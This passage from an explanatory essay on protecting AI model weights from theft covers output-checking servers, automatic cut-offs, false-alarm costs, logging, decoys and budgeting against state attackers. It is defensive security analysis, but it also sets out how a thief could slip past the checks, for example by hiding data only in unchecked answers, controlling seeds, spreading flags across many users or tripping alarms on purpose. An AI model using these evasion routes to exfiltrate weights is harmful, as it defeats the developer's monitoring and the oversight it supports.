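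The 200-fold slowdown is also measured against a thief who replaces every answer with stolen data. For a thief who could use only a tenth of that capacity, the slowdown is about 20-fold. Compressing the weights 16-fold would also cut the copying time from 200 days to about 13.

The authors divide thefts into three regimes by speed. A fast theft ends before people can react. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a response team time to step in. A slow theft takes months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth having. One of the researchers explained in a comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that caps are meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring and response to turn intermediate thefts into slow ones. If a thief compresses the weights heavily, checking answers may not slow the theft that much.

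### What the checking server has to be able to trust

The method assumes that an intruder has taken over the servers that run the model but not the rest of the system. The checking server must be trustworthy, the logs must be complete, and the intruder must not know which answers will be checked, or they could hide data only in the unchecked ones. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, checking 460 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them, though the server still has to recognize the hidden data.

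The intruder must also have no control over the seeds. Otherwise they could try different seeds until the model produced an answer that carried the right bits. That answer would match its seed, so it would pass the server's check.

The checking server also holds a copy of the weights, so it could become a new target. It is easier to protect than the servers that answer the public, because it can be slow and mostly disconnected and needs to send out little besides its verdicts.

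Even if all these conditions hold, the method covers only the model's answers, not a developer's laptop, a stolen backup or data hidden in the timing of messages. The tested models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Some versions of this technique would give a thief more room to hide data.

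The same check also finds ordinary faults. A server with a software bug produces answers that don't match their seeds, so a developer might want to pay for the system even if it never detects a theft.

### Cutting the connection automatically

Even Anthropic's 90-minute response in April 2026 would be far too slow against a thief who can copy a terabyte in 13 minutes. At that speed, the alarm has to cut the connection automatically, and people can review the decision afterward.

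The response to a failed check can be smaller than a full shutdown. Rinberg and colleagues suggest withholding the answer that failed and generating a new one. If the problem continues, the system can slow down the user or isolate the server. A person should have to approve restoring a connection, since an intruder who was cut off would first try to turn it back on.

The main drawback of checking tokens is false alarms. A terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens. If a developer checked 1% of that many tokens every day, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce 250,000 false flags a day, and a rate of 1% would produce 25 million. Nobody could investigate each one, and cutting a connection over a single odd token would make the service unusable. The developer therefore has to add up the flags for each user or server and act only when the total is unusual. But a thief can keep each total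 low by spreading the data over many users and servers, so no single way of adding up the flags catches everything.

An automatic cut-off is worth it if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss from a completed theft and C is the cost of the interruption. At Runpod's price of about $72 an hour, idling 1,000 eight-chip servers for an hour costs $72,000. If L is $200 million, the cut-off pays for itself even if only one alarm in about 2,800 is real. If refunds and lost customers raised the cost to $5 million, one alarm in 40 would have to be real.

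Quick cut-offs suit research clusters better, where an interruption annoys employees but not customers, while more selective ones suit public services. An attacker might set off alarms on purpose, hoping the developer will get tired of outages and loosen the rules. Isolating single servers instead of the whole service makes that tactic less effective.

### Which late measures still deserve money

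A developer should still spend something on the period after a theft, particularly on measures that cost little or also help earlier.

The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted 393 days, so one year of logs would miss its first 28 days. Google noticed Linwei Ding's earliest uploads about 19 months after he made them. Two years of logs would cover both cases. At SL4, RAND wants logs sent through one-way hardware to a separate network so that an intruder cannot edit them. Records of who accessed the weights take up little space, and a company that runs data centers can store even a terabyte of model answers a day, or 365 terabytes a year. Storing customers' conversations for two years raises privacy problems, however, so it makes sense to keep access records longer than conversations.

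Watermarks deserve a smaller budget. They are cheap to add, but they help only if the developer gets to read the stolen copy.

A rehearsed response plan is worth more, because largely the same people would respond to a late discovery and stop a theft in progress. The plan should settle who may disconnect a cluster at night, how to replace every key and which software makers to warn first. One of RAND's SL4 measures is a useful rehearsal. Harmless test software inside the protected system keeps trying to copy itself out, and a team of people looks for routes the software missed. If the software gets out, the developer has found a gap and can measure how long its staff took to notice.

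RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake weight file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Opening it sets off an alarm before the intruder reaches the real weights. Many experts doubt that decoys work, and a careful intruder may recognize them, so they are at most an inexpensive addition to other defenses.

### If the thief is a leading state

The strongest objection to spending mainly on prevention is that no defense is certain to stop a leading state. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, a developer might do better to prepare for the theft.

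RAND recommends protecting weights from very capable attackers with several layers of defense, each of which should be sufficient even if all the others fail. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of failing, all of them would fail together 9% of the time with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. Real layers are never fully independent, though. If there is a 5% chance that a corrupt administrator or a compromised supplier gets the thief past all of them at once, the total risk cannot fall below about 5%, however many layers the developer adds.

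How to split money between prevention and late response depends on how much prevention can achieve against a particular thief. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a completed theft does 100 units of harm, better prevention lowers the chance of a completed theft, and a better late response avoids 10% of the harm.

| Thief | Expected loss now | With better prevention | With a better late response |
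|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 20 (20% chance of theft) | 10 (10% chance) | 18 |
| Leading state | 90 (90% chance of theft) | 85 (85% chance) | 81 |

Prevention is clearly the better investment against the criminal group, but the late response is slightly better against the state, so the objection has some merit.

But prevention can reduce the harm even when the theft succeeds, which the example leaves out. A cap that stretches the copying from an hour to several months can greatly reduce what the thief gains, because free models may have nearly caught up by then. If the delay halved the harm from a theft, the expected loss from the state would fall from 90 to 45, even with the same chance of success. Slower copying also gives the developer more chances to notice it.

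A developer should therefore spend most of its budget on defenses that act before or during copying, even if it expects a state to get in. It can start removing stray copies and reducing the number of people with access immediately. Strict caps with automatic cut-offs should come next on the clusters that hold unreleased models, where they disrupt the least and a theft would give the thief the longest lead. Hardware encryption takes longer and depends partly on chip makers. The logs and the response plan need a modest but protected share of the budget, because a developer cannot recreate missing logs after it discovers a theft.
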